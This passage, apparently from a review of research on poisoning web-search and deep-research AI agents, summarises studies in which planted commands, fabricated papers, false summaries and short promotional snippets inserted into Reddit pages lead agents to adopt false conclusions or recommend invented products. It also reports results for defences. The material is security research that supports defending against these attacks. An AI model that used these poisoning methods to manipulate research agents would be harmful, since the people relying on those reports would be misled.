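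The September 2025 results covered 15 models, and the later version added two Claude models. The table averages the September results for four standard models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2) and ten reasoning models. It leaves out one Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in both reasoning and standard versions.

| Design and risk | Standard models | Reasoning models | Reasoning models except GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini |
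|---|---|---|---|
| Search workflow, planted commands | 83% | 52% | 63% |
| Search workflow, misinformation | 94% | 77% | 87% |
| Tool calling, planted commands | 65% | 44% | 55% |
| Tool calling, misinformation | 84% | 64% | 78% |

With a single search, the reasoning models' advantage was 31 points against commands and 17 against misinformation. Without the two GPT-5 models, the advantage falls to 19 and 8 points. The larger gain against commands matches what Song and colleagues found with two small models. But the reasoning and standard models differ in much more than reasoning, and four standard models are too few to give a reliable average. With tool calling, Kimi K2, a standard model, passed on misinformation in 61% of trials, a lower rate than every reasoning model except the two GPT-5 models.

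Dong and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, with reasoning turned off at Gemini's lowest setting. More reasoning did not clearly make either model safer, so the good results of the GPT-5 models may come from something else in their training.

GPT-5-mini's reasoning summaries hint at what helped. In the search workflow, the attack succeeded 15% of the time when the summary discussed the credibility of sources and 35% of the time when it didn't. A warning about the unreliable page itself showed no similar benefit. The attack succeeded in 19% of trials with a warning and 14% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Simpler tests also showed that a model can detect misinformation and still be influenced by it.

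Misinformation was probably the hardest risk because the cases concern events after the models' training. One question is about liver damage from a new migraine drug. A model can't check such a claim against its memory, and the other search results may not mention it.

Five of the models also ran in the deep research scaffold. The next table shows how often each passed on misinformation.

| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research scaffold |
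|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (standard) | 97% | 91% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 81% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 82% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 76% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 10% | 36% |

For four of the five models, the scaffold was much safer than a single search. With the scaffold, GPT-4.1-mini, the standard model, was about as safe as DeepSeek-R1 was with a single search. GPT-5-mini was safest when it chose its own searches.

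The test design favours repeated search, though, because the unreliable page appeared only in the first set of results and later searches returned only ordinary web pages. When the researchers forced an agent to search three times and put the page in the third set of results, the attack succeeded more often. On the real web, a page that ranks well for a topic would probably turn up in several searches. Luo and colleagues describe a study called *Breadcrumbing* in which attacks became much more successful once the attacker could add a coordinated entry to the results of every search.

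### One false document in a long investigation

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested longer tasks from a benchmark for research agents. For each of 100 tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. One task was to work out how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst, and its false conclusion was that a chemistry program has a new feature that solves the problem. The documents came in four styles and from sources at three levels of authority. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

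The tests covered two open-source frameworks, WebThinker and ByteDance's DeerFlow, each run with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it only quoted or rebutted it. The judge model's labels matched human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

By default, the agents could retrieve up to three false documents, written to look like academic papers from prestigious institutions. The table shows how adoption changed when the researchers varied one condition at a time.

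| Condition | Mean of six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No false document | 0% | not reported |
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents (default) | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority source | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Inserted in the first search | 40.5% | not tested |
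| Available during later searches | 44.2% | not tested |
| Inserted just before writing | 85.5% | not tested |

One planted document raised adoption from 0% to 54.7%, and adding up to four more raised it by only a few points. Because adoption was 0% without planted documents, the documents must have caused the adoptions. But the 0% is weak evidence of how accurate the agents normally are, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent software feature by itself.

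Timing made the biggest difference. Adoption was 45 points higher when the false documents were inserted just before writing than when they were inserted in the first search. The agents received the documents in both conditions, so retrieval doesn't explain the gap. Further research after an early exposure apparently gave the agent a chance to find better evidence or drop the claim. The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered, with adoption at 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

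The agents sensibly responded to signs of quality, but the open systems were affected more by the style of a paper, which anyone can imitate, than by the source's authority. Gemini was much more sensitive to authority. However, the researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they instead supplied the documents as files through its interface for local sources. Gemini may have treated them as the user's own material, so its results don't show how often it would find or believe such pages online.

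Adoption ranged from 50% for Qwen3.5-397B in WebThinker to 76% for Intern-S1-Pro in DeerFlow, and it did not fall steadily as the models' scores on a general capability index rose. Zhu and colleagues also found that, with Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a false document on 72% of tasks and DeerFlow on 94%, but once one was retrieved, adoption was similar (76% and 81%). This was the only model for which the difference between frameworks was clearly more than chance. WebThinker almost never gave the attacker's answer in Choi and colleagues' short-question tests, but that answer made no sense as a reply to the question, whereas the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' tests were plausible.

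Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where adoption without a defence was 60–76%. The first, a prompt telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources supported it, lowered adoption to 37–57%. The second, another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, adoption was 15–62%, and for Intern-S1-Pro the combination (62%) did no better than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same documents as the first agent, so it could find the false ones again and take them as support. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many true statements the defences removed.

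### Why checking one claim is easier

Before the tests began, five models with web search had each judged all 5,933 documents misleading. Three of those models later ran the research agents. Judging a document is a very different task from doing research, so these judgments don't establish that the agents recognized the documents as false and used them anyway.

A verifier receives one document and is asked whether its central claim is real. The question raises the possibility that the claim is false, and the verifier can use all its searches to check. A research agent has to cover a whole topic and has no indication which of its many sources needs checking. Even if it could expose the false claim about the software feature, it won't do so unless it looks into that feature.

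The verifiers' perfect record also results from how the documents were selected. When any verifier judged a document real, the researchers had it rewritten and checked again, and they kept only documents that all five rejected. They don't report how the verifiers did on true documents. A verifier that called every unfamiliar claim misleading would have passed this test, but it would be useless as a filter.

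*DRNOISE* (2026) shows more clearly what goes wrong during research. Its 100 tasks are questions about invented business records, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer, but no document states it. The experiment then adds one ordinary-looking summary that gives the wrong answer. The table shows average results over three runs for the four models that did well without the summary.

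| Model | Accuracy without false summary | Accuracy with it | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

In every GPT-5.4 run with the false summary, the agent retrieved both the summary and at least one true record. But it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16% of runs instead of 45%. It seems to have stopped searching once it had something that looked like an answer.

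A further test supports this explanation. In the run used for follow-up experiments, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly when it had to search. When the researchers put all the records and the false summary into its prompt, it answered 91 correctly. Since the model could usually answer correctly with all the evidence in front of it, most of its failures came from stopping its search too early.

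This seems to conflict with Korn's finding that agentic search resisted false passages better than a single search. The likely reason is that Korn's passages stated the correct answer, whereas in *DRNOISE* the agent had to work it out from scattered records while the false document stated an answer directly. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the true answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12 to 63. Real research tasks often require combining scattered evidence, so Korn's results may overstate how well agentic search resists misinformation in them.

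A general instruction to verify the evidence raised accuracy only from 12 to 28. More specific guidance to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67. But that guidance is tailored to one form of false document, and an operator wouldn't normally know what form the next one will take.

### Short additions to pages that agents already use

An attacker can target research agents by adding text to an existing page instead of publishing a new one and hoping that it ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these agents often return to the same Reddit threads and other user-written pages when they answer related questions. They simulated an attack, without changing the real pages, by adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one such page. They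 tested three open-source agents on 176 questions in 11 topic groups. The table shows the results.

| Agent | Page returned | Report cited the page | Report named the invented item | Named it when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The last column shows that 38–51% of reports named the invented item when the search had returned the page. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. The paper's abstract incorrectly calls the 38–51% a citation rate, and Luo and colleagues repeat this.

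The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads and the added text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. In a separate test on 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist. An agent that compares sources for conflicts would have little to notice here, because these questions call for opinions and recommendations, and an unfamiliar name doesn't contradict any of them.

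The obvious defence is to exclude user-written pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, which reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The report's quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and its sources became slightly less diverse. They say blocking degrades reports, but the declines they measured are small. They argue that their scores don't fully capture the loss of first-hand experience, which could matter a lot for a question about cancelling a broadband contract. Blocking also wouldn't stop false claims on other sites.

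On the same questions, such pages made up 0.4% of the citations from OpenAI's research agent, compared with 12.1% for Gemini Deep Research. The researchers didn't attack either product, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web.

### What the newer studies compare

Zhang and colleagues ran all three attacked agents on GPT-4o-mini, a standard model, so their results can't show whether reasoning helps. Zhu and colleagues and *DRNOISE* tested recent models but didn't run a standard RAG system on the same tasks or switch reasoning on and off. The agents they tested reached false conclusions at high rates, which shows that these agents remain vulnerable, but a standard system might have done better or worse. GPT-5.4 scored 91 with all the records in its prompt, but that isn't a standard RAG result, since a single search would rarely find every record.

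For their survey, Luo and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2026 and analysed 34. None of these studies tracked poisoned web content through a commercial research product to the final report. The closest to a newer comparison is *HAE-GEO*, a test of ten search agents. According to the survey, agentic search made the agents more likely to resist false evidence in the end, but no better at recognising it. When several false pages supported one another, the agents became worse at recognising them.

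The survey also reports a new experiment on planning, a stage that only nine of the 34 studies examined. The attacker introduces a made-up measure for comparing products, without giving the agent any instructions. If the agent adopts the measure, it may organise its research around a comparison that the attacker's product wins. Over 3,520 simulated research runs, this made the attacker's product the top choice in 16–28% of reports, while planted commands had almost no effect. Prompting the agent to verify its evidence reduced the attack's success but also made the research clearly less useful.
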